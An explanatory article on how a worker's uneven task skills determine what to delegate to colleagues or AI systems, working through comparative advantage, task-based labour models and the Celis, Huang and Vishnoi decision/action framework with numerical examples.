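# Dividing work between people and AI: how a worker's uneven skills decide what to delegate

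## Jobs, tasks and uneven skills

Dividing work between people and AI means deciding which parts of a job a worker should keep, which should go to a colleague and which should go to an AI system, such as a chatbot that drafts text or an agent that carries out a series of steps on a computer. Economists describe a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which is a piece of work that one person or machine can take on. A financial adviser's tasks, for example, include researching investments, advising clients, keeping records and finding new customers. Economists describe the worker as a skill profile, which is a list of how well that person performs each task. An AI has a skill profile too. Delegation means handing a task to a colleague or an AI while remaining responsible for the result. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how the worker's skill profile compares with that of the colleague or AI.

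For a long time, economists used the simpler assumption that each worker has a single skill level. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo explain in *Tasks at work* (2025) that early research on wage inequality put skilled and unskilled labour into a single production function for the whole economy and treated technology as multiplying the output of one group or the other. In these models, technology that makes skilled workers more productive always raises the real wages of low-skill workers too, even while inequality grows. That result follows from the models' assumptions and fits the evidence poorly, since the real wages of less-educated Americans have stagnated or fallen over the past several decades.

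A single skill level also hides what happens within a job. In two examples from *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), bank tellers moved from handling cash to serving customers and radiologists moved from reading films to planning interventions, but their job titles stayed the same. Using a single level to decide what to delegate has a more basic problem, because two workers can be equally good at a job overall but need help with different parts of it.

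### Ana, Ben and the AI

Suppose Ana and Ben are advisers in the same firm. Each case needs research and then client advice. The table shows how many minutes of human time each route takes.

| | Research | Client advice | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, unaided | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Ben, unaided | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Supervising the AI | 20 | 90 | 110 |

The last row is the time a person spends writing instructions for the AI, reading its output and correcting it until it is as good as unaided work. We assume for now that Ana and Ben supervise equally fast and that running the AI costs almost nothing.

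Ana and Ben should each hand over a task when supervising the AI takes less time than doing the task themselves. Both should therefore delegate research, which takes 20 minutes to supervise and would otherwise take Ana 60 minutes and Ben 30. Both should keep advice, because supervising it takes 90 minutes, while doing it takes Ana 30 and Ben 60. Ana now finishes a case in 50 minutes and Ben in 80. Over an eight-hour day, Ana's output rises 80 percent, from a little over five cases to 9.6, while Ben's rises only 12.5 percent, to six. A manager who knew only that both took 90 minutes per case without the AI would have expected it to help them equally.

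Ana has another option, which is to give the research to Ben. He needs 30 minutes for it, and passing it over has a hand-off cost as well, because Ana must explain the client's situation and later read her way into Ben's findings. Call that cost *h*, in minutes of Ana's time. Minute for minute Ben loses, since 30 + *h* is more than 20 whatever *h* is. But the 30 minutes are Ben's and the 20 are Ana's, and they need not be worth the same. If a minute of Ben's time is worth *v* minutes of Ana's, Ben is the better choice when

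30*v* + *h* < 20.

If the hand-off takes no time, giving the task to Ben is worthwhile when his minute is worth less than two thirds of hers. If the hand-off takes ten minutes, his minute has to be worth less than one third of hers. If it takes 20 minutes or more, giving him the task is not worthwhile even if he would otherwise be idle.

What fixes *v* is the other work that each of them would be doing. Say the firm has a queue of clients whose research is ready and who are waiting for advice. In 30 minutes Ben could have given half an advice session. In the 20 minutes that Ana spends supervising the AI, she could have given two thirds of one. Sending the research to Ben therefore costs the firm less advice, provided the hand-off takes Ana under five minutes. (Better still, Ben takes the research and supervises the AI on it himself. That uses 20 of his minutes, a third of a session, and the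 arrangement then beats Ana's supervising the AI herself as long as the hand-off stays under ten minutes.)

### Absolute and comparative advantage

The AI has an absolute advantage over Ben in research, because the research takes 20 minutes of human time with the AI and 30 minutes when Ben does it. Comparative advantage depends on what each performer gives up to do the task. With clients waiting, Ben gives up half an advice session to do the research, while Ana with the AI gives up two thirds of one. Ben therefore has the comparative advantage even though he is slower, so the fastest performer is not always the one who should do a task.

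The idea goes back to Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), which applied it to countries. In his example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it is better at both. Portugal still gains by making only wine and buying its cloth from England. If they trade these quantities one for one, Portugal gets cloth that would have taken 90 men to make at home in exchange for wine that took 80, and England gets wine that would have taken 120 men in exchange for cloth that took 100.

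Ricardo applied the argument to two workmen in a footnote to the same chapter, *On Foreign Trade*. One of them is better than the other by 20 percent at making hats and by a third at making shoes. If the weaker man makes one hat or one pair of shoes in a given time, the stronger makes 1.2 hats or 1.33 pairs. In the time he takes to make a pair of shoes, the stronger man could make 0.9 of a hat, while the weaker man could make a whole one. The stronger man should therefore make only shoes and leave the hats to the other, even though he is better at making both. This reasoning depends on the stronger man's time being limited. If he could make all the shoes and hats that anyone wanted, he would have no reason to leave hats to anybody.

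Ricardo's workmen need someone to assign them. In 1951 the economist A. D. Roy asked what happens when people choose for themselves, in a village where they can either fish or hunt rabbits. Autor (2026), in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, gives the modern form of the model. Person *i* would earn a log wage of μ<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub> in occupation *j*, where μ<sub>j</sub> is the average log wage that the occupation offers to the population at large and ε<sub>ij</sub> is that person's own skill at it. The person picks occupation 1 over occupation 0 when

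ε<sub>i1</sub> − ε<sub>i0</sub> > μ<sub>0</sub> − μ<sub>1</sub>.

Only the difference between the two skills affects the choice. Suppose someone can catch 20 fish or 10 rabbits in a day, and a fish sells for £1 and a rabbit for £3. They would earn £20 by fishing and £30 by hunting, so they hunt, even if they are the best fisher in the village.

An occupation can fill up with people who are below average at it. This happens when the two skills go together closely in the population and people differ more in the other skill, so the most able people choose the occupation where ability matters more. Autor also shows that this cannot happen in both occupations at once. The pay gap between hunters and fishers is a poor guide to what a fisher would gain by switching, because it partly reflects who chose which occupation, as lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare point out. Comparisons between workers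 who delegate a task to an AI and workers who do not have the same problem. Ana has four times as much reason to delegate research as Ben has, so her results would badly overstate what he would gain.

### From occupations to tasks

Each of Roy's villagers sells one skill and doesn't use the other, but most jobs don't allow that. An adviser who is slow at research has to do it anyway, delegate it or find another job. To study such cases, economists had to look at the separate tasks within an occupation. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) did the most to start that research.

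"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" examines what computers do that raises demand for educated workers. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. In the paper's model, each worker has a separate productivity for each kind of task and chooses between the two kinds, as in Roy's model. Computers substitute perfectly for people in routine tasks, and more routine input makes nonroutine work more productive. As computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls, and workers move to nonroutine tasks in order of comparative advantage.

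They tested this on American data from 1960 to 1998, matching a government dictionary of job requirements to census and survey records. Routine work declined from the 1970s on, and the shift was concentrated in the industries computerising fastest. When they translated these changes into demand for education, their model accounted for 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, which would not have shown up in a study of job titles alone.

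Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 model combined this approach with Ricardo's. It has low-, middle- and high-skill workers and tasks ordered by complexity, and higher-skill workers have a comparative advantage in more complex tasks. This still ranks workers on a single scale, whereas recent models give each worker a profile of several skills. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) gives every worker five separate skills and every task its own requirements. A worker's productivity at a task depends on how well their skills match those requirements.

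The approach has weaknesses. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that in the baseline models, workers who lose tasks to a machine move smoothly to other work, perhaps at lower pay, whereas real workers spend time unemployed or find that their skills do not fit. Tasks are also hard to identify and measure, especially when the technology is changing them.

### Automation and augmentation

Describing work as tasks also gives fairly exact meanings to "automation" and "augmentation", which people use loosely. In automation, a machine takes over a task from the worker, while in augmentation, a tool makes the worker more productive at a task she still does. Ana automates her research when she hands it to the AI and keeps only the supervision. If she had instead bought a better search tool and done the same research herself in 40 minutes instead of 60, that would be augmentation. In Althoff and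 Reichardt's model, augmentation raises a multiplier on human output at the task, and automation adds the task to those that capital can perform. The model also includes simplification, in which a tool lowers the skill that the task requires.

None of these terms implies that the worker comes out ahead or behind. Ana is better off with her research automated, at least if she keeps the time she saves. Acemoglu and colleagues object to using "augmenting technology" for everything that works alongside people, because a tool that raises workers' output at some of their current tasks can lower their real wages. This is most likely when customers want only a fixed amount of that work, so fewer workers are needed as each gets faster. In their framework, new tasks for people, such as the programming and integration work that computers created, always raise the wages of those who do them.

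The distinction also appears in wage data. Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, and followed them from 1980 to 2016. Relative to other groups, wages fell by 12 percent in a group that lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation and rose by 8.5 percent in a group that gained 10 percent in new tasks. Because these figures compare groups, they leave out any productivity gains that reached everyone. The period also ended before generative AI was in use at work.

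Automating one task also changes the share of time a worker spends on the others. Advice used to take a third of Ana's time on a case. With the AI doing research, it takes 30 minutes of 50, or 60 percent, so she now spends most of her day on the task she is good at. An adviser with the opposite strengths would spend most of the day on the task he is bad at. For this reason, Freund and Mann argue in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* that the effect of automation on a worker's wage depends on how skilled the worker is at every task, including those that have not been automated.

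### A moving profile

The AI's row in the table changes from one model to the next. AI systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder to a person. In 2003 Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of what computers could not do. Robotaxis now do the first and banking apps do the second. Autor and colleagues argued that programmers cannot write down rules that nobody can state, but current AI gets round this by learning the rules from large amounts of data. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that the line between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer marks what machines can do. They propose sorting tasks into simple and complex ones by the knowledge they need, the clarity of the goal, the context required and how far their parts depend on one another.

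Suppose the next model cuts the supervision needed for client advice from 90 minutes to 45. Ben should now delegate his advice as well, which saves him another 15 minutes per case. Ana should still advise clients herself, because she needs only 30 minutes. The new model saves her no additional time, although she gained the most from the old one. Forecasts therefore have to allow for an unknown future AI profile, and Althoff and Reichardt run theirs under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

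The right division is easy to see when there are only two tasks and the time each takes is known. Real jobs have dozens of tasks, some of them hard to separate, and an AI's mistakes may go unnoticed unless someone checks for them, so working out who should do each task takes a model. The model also has to include the value of the division. Ana's 40 minutes are worth a good deal if clients are waiting and very little if none are. Who gets the gain is a separate question. Ana might take on more cases and earn more, or she might go home early. Or her firm might charge less per case, and pay her less for each one, because every competitor has bought the same AI.

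## Dividing a job by subskill between a person and an AI

Ana and Ben each either gave a whole task to the AI or kept it. They could also have split a task with the AI, so that one decided what to do and the other did it. For example, Ana might choose which funds to compare for a client and leave the AI to write the comparison. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2025) model this kind of split in *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work*. They calculate how likely a worker is to do a job well enough, and how much that probability rises when a person and an AI each do the part they are better at.

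Their model divides every skill into a decision-level subskill, working out what to do, and an action-level subskill, carrying it out. In programming, choosing an algorithm is a decision and writing the code is an action. Employers' usual measures mix the two. A programmer who fixes 18 bugs against a target of 20 scores 90 percent, but the score doesn't show whether she misdiagnosed the other two or understood them and got the repair wrong. An AI that writes good code but diagnoses badly would help her only if the repairs were the problem.

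### From subskills to a finished job

Each subskill has a difficulty *s* between 0, the easiest, and 1, the hardest. A worker has one ability for decisions and another for actions, and average performance falls as difficulty rises. In the version that Celis and colleagues use most, it falls in a straight line:

average performance = 1 − (1 − ability) × *s*.

"Ability" here means how well a worker does on the hardest subskill. A worker with a decision ability of 0.4 averages 0.4 on the hardest decisions, 0.7 on decisions of medium difficulty and 1 on the easiest. A worker "at 0.5/0.4" has a decision ability of 0.5 and an action ability of 0.4.

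Performance also varies by chance, since people have bad days and an AI can give different answers to the same request. The model therefore adds independent random noise of size σ to each subskill. The error on a subskill is 1 minus the performance.

These errors combine in stages: from the two subskills to the skill, from skills to the tasks that need them, and from tasks to the job. The simplest way to combine them is to average at every stage. If all *n* skills count equally, the error for the whole job is

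Err = (1/2*n*) × Σ<sub>j</sub> (ζ<sub>j1</sub> + ζ<sub>j2</sub>),

where ζ<sub>j1</sub> and ζ<sub>j2</sub> are the errors on the decision and action halves of skill *j*. The job succeeds if Err is no higher than a threshold τ, so the probability of success is *P* = Pr[Err ≤ τ]. Averaging lets good work on one subskill make up for poor work on another. The model can also take the largest error instead of the average, which makes the job only as good as its worst part.

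When the subskills have an average difficulty of 0.5, a worker with decision ability *d* and action ability *a* has an expected error of

E(*d*, *a*) = 0.25(2 − *d* − *a*).

For a worker with abilities of 0.5 and 0.4, this comes to 0.275. If the employer tolerates an error of at most 0.25, this worker fails more often than not and needs another 0.1 in either ability to reach the threshold.

### Why a small gain in ability can matter a lot

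The error on a job with 20 skills is an average of 40 separate errors. Good and bad luck mostly cancel, so the actual error is usually close to the expected one. Lowering a worker's expected error from slightly above the threshold to slightly below it therefore turns nearly certain failure into nearly certain success. Celis and colleagues call this jump a phase transition, the physics term for an abrupt change such as freezing.

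Their theorem holds action ability and noise fixed and varies decision ability. Let *d*\* be the decision ability at which the expected error equals τ, and let θ be a probability below one half. Then

*P* ≤ θ if *d* ≤ *d*\* − γ, and *P* ≥ 1 − θ if *d* ≥ *d*\* + γ,

where γ = *L*√(*n*(σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>²) ln(1/θ)) / *M*.

Here σ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>2</sub> are the noise in decisions and in actions. *L* is the largest change in the job's error per unit change in one subskill's error, and *M* is the smallest drop in expected error per unit increase in decision ability. With simple averaging, *L* is 1/(2*n*) and *M* is about 0.25, so γ becomes 2σ√(2 ln(1/θ)/*n*) when both kinds of noise equal σ. The transition is narrower for more consistent workers and for jobs with more skills.

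Celis and colleagues simulated a job with 20 skills, a threshold of 0.25, an action ability of 0.4 and noise of 0.1. Increasing decision ability from 0.492 to 0.513 raised the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.8. The theorem guarantees that rise only if decision ability increases by about 0.16, so the simulated transition is much sharper than the guaranteed one.

The transition also happens at a different ability from the one the short formula predicts. With an average difficulty of 0.5, *d*\* would be 0.6, but the simulated worker crosses the threshold at about 0.5. Celis and colleagues drew the difficulties at random, and their result implies that this draw averaged about 0.456. A deviation of that size is ordinary with 40 draws. Yet misjudging a job's difficulty by that much moves *d*\* by about 0.1, nearly five times the width of the transition. An employer could therefore know that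 a little training would greatly improve some worker's results without knowing which worker that is.

How sharply success rises with ability depends on luck cancelling out across subskills. With noise of 0.5 instead of 0.1, ability must rise by about 0.1 to lift the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. Luck also cancels less when errors rise and fall together, as they do when a tired worker does everything badly. If the job's error is its largest single error and only one subskill is hard, there is nothing to cancel, so success rises gradually with ability.

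### Combining two workers

Suppose worker 1 is better at decisions and worker 2 is better at actions. Celis and colleagues define a merged worker who has the decision ability of worker 1 and the action ability of worker 2. Their merging theorem compares this merged worker with worker 2 alone. If

E(*d*<sub>1</sub> − γ<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ τ ≤ E(*d*<sub>2</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>),

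then *P*<sub>12</sub> − *P*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1 − 2θ. The margins γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> come from the same formula as before, with each worker's own decision noise. In words, merging helps a great deal when worker 2 would clearly miss the threshold alone and would clearly meet it with worker 1's decisions. A matching condition on action ability covers the gain over worker 1.

Their example has one worker at 0.5/0.4 and another at 0.4/0.5, with 20 skills, noise of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.25. They report that each succeeds with probability 0.4 alone and that the merged worker, at 0.5/0.5, succeeds with probability 1. The short formula gives a smaller increase in the probability of success. At an average difficulty of 0.5, the expected error is 0.275 for each worker alone and 0.25 for the merged one. The merged worker's expected error equals the threshold, so it succeeds about half the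 time, while each worker alone succeeds about one time in 25.

The published jump therefore depends on which difficulties came up. An average difficulty of 0.456, which the earlier simulation implies, gives expected errors of 0.251 alone and 0.228 merged. The probabilities are then a little under a half and about 0.96, close to what Celis and colleagues report. The theorem does not cover this example, because at that level of noise it guarantees a gain of 0.6 only if the two workers' decision abilities differ by about 0.8, and here they differ by 0.1.

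Complementary skills aren't enough, either. If the employer tolerated an error of 0.35, each worker would succeed alone and merging them would add nothing. If the employer tolerated only 0.2, even the merged worker would nearly always fail.

The example also assumes that worker 2 carries out worker 1's decisions as if both were one person, without misreading an instruction or needing an explanation. Merging the workers lowers the expected error by only 0.025, so misunderstandings that added that much error would cancel the gain.

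The model also assumes that nobody runs short of time, so each subskill goes to whoever performs it better, and absolute advantage alone decides the division of work. Because the model measures only accuracy, it leaves out the lower value of Ben's time, which sometimes made him the right choice for Ana's research. It also leaves out the forty minutes saved on a case and the price of the AI.

### The computer-programmer example

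Celis and colleagues applied the model to the job of computer programmer. They took 18 skills and 17 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and estimated abilities from BIG-bench Lite, a set of 24 tests for language models that people also took. The AI is PaLM, a Google model from 2022, so the results are not a guide to current systems. The average human test-taker has an estimated ability of 0.22, and PaLM has 0.08. At a threshold of 0.45, the person succeeds with probability 0.55 and PaLM with probability 0.00. The average test-taker is a weak programmer, scoring only 15 percent on the benchmark's debugging test.

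Celis and colleagues divided each skill into a decision subskill and an action subskill, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate the share λ of the skill that consists of decisions. For programming, the estimate was 0.4. Programming has a difficulty of 0.70, so its decision subskill gets 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28 and its action subskill gets the remaining 0.42.

They state that the two halves add up to *s*, but with the formula they print for the action half, 1 − (1 − λ)*s*, they don't. The action half of programming comes to 0.58, for a total of 0.86. Mathematics, which GPT-4o rated as pure decision, gets an action half with a difficulty of 1, the hardest possible, when it should be 0. The formula is probably a misprint, since their table of subskills uses (1 − λ)*s*, which does preserve the sum, and the 0.55 for the human worker fits the table.

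GPT-4o's ratings are a bigger worry. The model also chose which skills each task needs, and it left mathematics, reading comprehension and complex problem solving out of all 17 tasks. All three are mainly decision skills, and a worker could be very bad at them without affecting the calculated success. GPT-4o also rated the difficulty of the benchmark tests, apparently from a prompt that included the table of scores. If so, that would help explain why scores fall neatly as difficulty rises. The printed ratings are also in reverse order, with the debugging test at the easy end. The general pattern held when Celis and colleagues randomly rewired five links between tasks and skills and when they tried other kinds of noise, but neither change tests whether the ratings are right.

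Splitting each skill into a decision half and an action half lowers the same person's probability of success from 0.84 to 0.55. Most of the drop comes from skills that GPT-4o rates as all decision or all action. The other half of such a skill gets a difficulty of 0, where average performance is perfect and noise can only make it worse.

The phase transition is also far less sharp here. Lifting the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.8 takes an increase in decision ability from 0.07 to 0.34, about 13 times the increase in the simulated job. The job's error varies more because programming carries 26 percent of the weight, so bad luck there has less to offset it, and because Celis and colleagues set the noise by how far the benchmark scores scatter around the fitted line. If each subskill has a 40 percent chance of following the worker's general state that day, the increase needed grows to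 0.44. On these numbers, a programmer would need a lot of training in decisions, which is more than "a small change in ability".

To study merging in this job, the researchers replaced PaLM with a hypothetical AI that is weak at decisions and equally good at actions of every difficulty. If its action ability is 0.8, the AI should write the code, because the person averages only 0.67 at that. The person should still act on a judgment once it is made, an easy action at which they average 0.89. When the AI's action ability is between 0.78 and 0.82, dividing the subskills this way makes success almost certain, although neither the person nor the AI alone gets above 0.6. This division may also require a hand-off within almost every task, and the result doesn't yet account for any losses from hand-offs.

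This division works only if someone knows how able the person and the AI are at each subskill. If a manager overrates an AI's action ability at 0.7 when it is really 0.6, the AI would take over writing code from this person and do it worse. Celis and colleagues find in simulations that such overrating can make the merged worker less successful than the better performer alone. (Their own example, an AI with an ability of 0.2 overrated by 14 percent, doesn't fit their rule, because the person is above 0.55 on every action subskill in the job and would keep them all.) Underrating people also leads to mistakes. If decision abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a firm rates everyone at half their true level, then by their formula the firm would wrongly give about a quarter of the well-qualified programmers no more than a 60 percent chance of success.

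### When AI help narrows the gap between workers

In 2023 Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that AI help raised output most among the less skilled agents in customer service. Celis and colleagues call this narrowing productivity compression, and they derive it from the merging theorem. They measure it as

PC = |*P*<sub>2</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>| − |*P*′<sub>2</sub> − *P*′<sub>1</sub>|,

where the first term is the gap in success between two people working alone and the second is the gap once each works with the AI. Their corollary gives PC ≥ 1 − 2θ under several conditions. The two people have the same decision ability, and it is higher than the AI's. The weaker one clearly misses the threshold alone because of poor action ability, and the stronger one clearly meets it. Good decisions combined with the AI's actions clearly meet it too.

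This result depends mostly on equal decision ability. The table applies the short formula to three workers and an AI that has an action ability of 0.5 and makes poor decisions. Each worker keeps the decisions and uses the AI for actions if the AI is better at them than the worker.

| Worker | Decision/action ability | Expected error alone | Expected error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.6/0.3 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
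| Dan | 0.6/0.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Eve | 0.4/0.3 | 0.325 | 0.275 |

Carla and Dan fit the corollary. With a threshold of 0.25 and little noise, only Dan succeeds alone, but both succeed with the AI. Celis and colleagues get a similar result for the programmer job, where an AI with an action ability of 0.8 removes 0.8 of the gap between workers with action abilities of 0.1 and 0.8.

Carla and Eve both fail alone. With the AI, Carla succeeds but Eve still fails, because the AI makes up for poor execution and Eve's main weakness is poor decisions. The AI lowers each woman's expected error by 0.05, so the difference between their errors stays the same. The difference in their success grows because the threshold lies between their new errors. With a looser threshold of 0.3, Carla would succeed alone and Eve would succeed with the AI's help, so the AI would narrow the difference in their success.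 Whether AI help narrows a gap therefore depends on how the workers' skills differ and how good the work has to be.

Customer-service output also differs from *P*, the probability of success. Celis and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the time per job stays constant, so that problems solved per hour rise in proportion to *P*. If the AI mainly makes people faster, the corollary doesn't explain the change in customer-service output.

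### Are decisions the human part?

The theorems would apply equally well if the AI made the decisions and the person carried them out. Giving the decisions to people rests on the premise that people are good at making them. The lay summary of *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* describes decisions as an area where "humans typically excel". Vishnoi's *The Anatomy of Work in the Age of AI* goes further: "Execution can be delegated. Judgment cannot." The PaLM data don't support this premise. The benchmark doesn't separate decisions from actions, so Celis and colleagues gave PaLM the same fitted line for both, and that line is below the human one everywhere. A person with the fitted human profile would therefore gain nothing from merging with PaLM.

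Research on AI agents has found weaknesses in both planning and execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated execution by removing any need to plan. The researchers gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named a word at each turn, and had the models look up its number and keep a running total. Most models were nearly perfect at the first step, but even the best in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later. Models that reason at length before answering avoided this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. So in 2025, poor execution was a weakness of some AI systems and much less of one in others.

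*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) supports the premise better. It traces failures on long tasks to short-sighted early choices, from which the agents rarely recovered, and finds that making the agents look ahead explicitly helped a lot. But in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the largest gains came from improving execution. Adding a separate procedure for carrying out each type of plan raised success from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on a benchmark of software repairs. All three experiments compare AI systems with other AI systems or with modified versions of themselves, whereas dividing a job requires comparing an AI with a particular person on the same subskill.

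Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 real sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

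This division resembles the one that Celis and colleagues assume, but it draws the line between planning and execution in a different place. Vishnoi lists the choice of programming language among a programmer's decisions, while Anthropic counts it as execution, most of which people now leave to Claude. The figures also don't show whether people or Claude would decide better. People may keep the planning because they know what they want, not because Claude would plan badly.

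Anthropic's figures on expertise are relevant to Carla and Eve. When users seemed to be novices at the task, 15 percent of sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests. For users who seemed to be at an intermediate level or above, the figure was 28 to 33 percent. An AI that mainly carries out plans would produce this pattern, since it helps most when the person knows what to ask for. But a model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts. There are also no results for the same people working without Claude, so the gap between novices and experts might have been wider without it.

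*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) assumes that tools for thinking replace skill at implementation but may or may not make judgment more valuable, depending on the tool. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which people's gains from AI first become more equal as it improves, because it evens out raw skill, and then less equal, because people differ in judgment.

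The table shows how the results depend on the AI's decision ability. If that is also 0.5, Eve should hand over her decisions too. Her expected error falls to 0.25 while Carla's stays at 0.225, so the difference between them halves. If the AI's decision ability is 0.7, Carla, Dan and Eve all get an expected error of 0.2 by handing over everything. They then have nothing left to do, because the model has no step in which a person checks the AI's work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds that step and its cost.

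## Which help is worth a given worker's time

Celis and colleagues' model doesn't account for the worker's limited time. A busy worker like Ana benefits from help only if it is worth more than the work she gives up to get it. Economists worked out when this is true for help from colleagues well before they did for help from AI.

### Trading tasks with a colleague

*The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) models teamwork as trade. Two workers each have to complete a range of tasks, much as Ricardo's two countries each want both cloth and wine. Each can do every task alone, or do extra work on some tasks and trade it for work on others. Trading wastes some effort because the workers have to explain what they want and fit the pieces together. Each worker has a social skill between 0 and 1, and the product of the two skills, S\*, is the fraction of a traded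 task that remains after the trade. If both workers have a social skill of 0.82, they lose about a third of everything they trade.

Deming arranges the tasks in a line that runs from worker 1's strongest comparative advantage to worker 2's. A parameter θ sets how much the two workers' relative productivity changes along the line. If they are equally able overall and θ is 1, worker 1 is 2.7 times as productive as worker 2 at one end, and worker 2 is 2.7 times as productive at the other. They trade the tasks near the ends. In the middle, neither is enough better than the other to make up for the loss, so both do those tasks for themselves. The share of tasks in the middle is

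untraded share = −ln(S\*) / θ.

If S\* is two thirds and the workers are equally able, they leave 41 percent of tasks untraded when θ is 1, and Deming's wage equations imply that trading the rest raises each worker's output by 9 percent. When θ is 2, they leave 20 percent untraded and gain 37 percent. If trading caused no losses, the gains would be 28 and 65 percent, respectively. Two people who communicate badly may not trade at all. When θ is 1, for example, trade stops once S\* falls to 0.37.

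The model predicts that social skill pays best in jobs where people's productivity varies most from task to task, which Deming takes to be the less routine ones. It also predicts a larger benefit for able workers, who have more to trade. Deming tested this on Americans who were 14 to 22 years old in 1979. Among people with the same cognitive test score, those with one standard deviation more social skill earned 5.5 percent more per hour, and the difference was larger among people with high scores. The overall difference fell to about 3 percent once he controlled for schooling and other traits. His measure of social skill combines how outgoing people said they were with their participation in school clubs and sports. Nobody observed these workers trading tasks, and outgoing people may earn more for other reasons, such as interviewing well.

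### An AI as a coworker

When a colleague helps Ana, she does some of his work in return. An AI requires no work in return, but she has to spend time supervising it. Koren, Bárany and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, therefore model it as a coworker that produces a fixed mix of tasks for as long as someone supervises it. The mix might be research alone, or two parts research to one part client advice. The AI's capability, χ, is how much of the mix it produces if the worker spends the whole day supervising. A worker who supervises for a fraction λ of the day has 1 − λ left for her own work, and she chooses λ and her own mix of tasks to maximize output.

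Whether she should supervise at all depends on the shadow price of each task, meaning the extra output she would get from a little more of that task. A task that she already has plenty of has a low shadow price, even if it takes up most of her day. To value a day of supervision, multiply the amount of each task that the AI would produce by its shadow price and add up the results. Her own day has a value at the same prices. She should start using the AI if

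χ(*p*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub>) > ϱ,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shadow prices before she has the AI, *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> describe the AI's mix, and ϱ is the value of a day of her own work. (The prices and the mix are both vectors of length 1.)

Koren and colleagues then choose standard functional forms for the worker and the job, which give the shadow prices directly:

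*p*<sub>i</sub> is proportional to (*r*<sub>i</sub> / *s*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>1/(γ+σ)</sup>.

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is how much the job requires task *i* and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the worker's skill at it. The elasticity of transformation, γ, measures how easily the worker can move effort from one task to another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another in the finished work. So a task has a high shadow price when the job requires a lot of it and the worker has little skill at it.

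### Two tools for Ana and Ben

In a full day, Ana could do the research for eight cases or the advice for sixteen. If one unit is eight cases' worth of either task, she could do one unit of research or two of advice. When γ is 1, a full day on one task yields the square root of the worker's skill at that task, so Ana's skill is 1 at research and 4 at advice. Suppose the job requires both tasks equally and σ is also 1.

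Without an AI, Ana does best by spending half her day on each task, which gives her 1.41 units of advice and 0.71 of research. Her shadow prices are 0.447 for advice and 0.894 for research, so a little more research is worth twice as much to her as a little more advice. To simplify the arithmetic, we can rescale these prices to 1 and 2. Her day without AI is worth 1.41 + 2 × 0.71 = 2.83. A day supervising a research tool with capability χ is worth 2χ, so she should use the tool if χ is above 1.41. A day supervising an advice tool is worth only χ, so that tool needs a capability above 2.83.

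Ben has the opposite skills, which reverses the ranking.

| Tool | Outproduces Ana above | Worth Ana's time above | Outproduces Ben above | Worth Ben's time above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Client advice only | 2 | 2.83 | 1 | 1.41 |

A tool that "outproduces" a worker has an absolute advantage in the task, and a tool is worth using only if it has one. If a research tool's capability were only 0.9, Ana could get more research done by using the supervision time to do it herself.

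But an absolute advantage isn't enough to make a tool worth Ana's time. Suppose the research tool has a capability of 1.2, against the 1 unit that Ana could produce. If she spent a tenth of her day supervising it, her output would fall by almost 2 percent, even if she rearranged the rest of her day as well as possible. Each extra hour she spends on a task adds less than the one before, so when she splits her day evenly between two tasks, she gets 71 percent of a full day's output on each, rather than 50 percent. Supervision takes time from this more productive mixed day, and the tool has to make up for the lost output.

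How much a tool must outperform the worker to be worth using therefore depends on γ, which Koren and colleagues do not estimate. If each case's research took Ana an hour however she arranged her day, γ would be infinite, and any tool more productive than her would be worth using. Her original timetable relied on this assumption, so she only needed to compare 20 minutes of supervision with 60 minutes of research.

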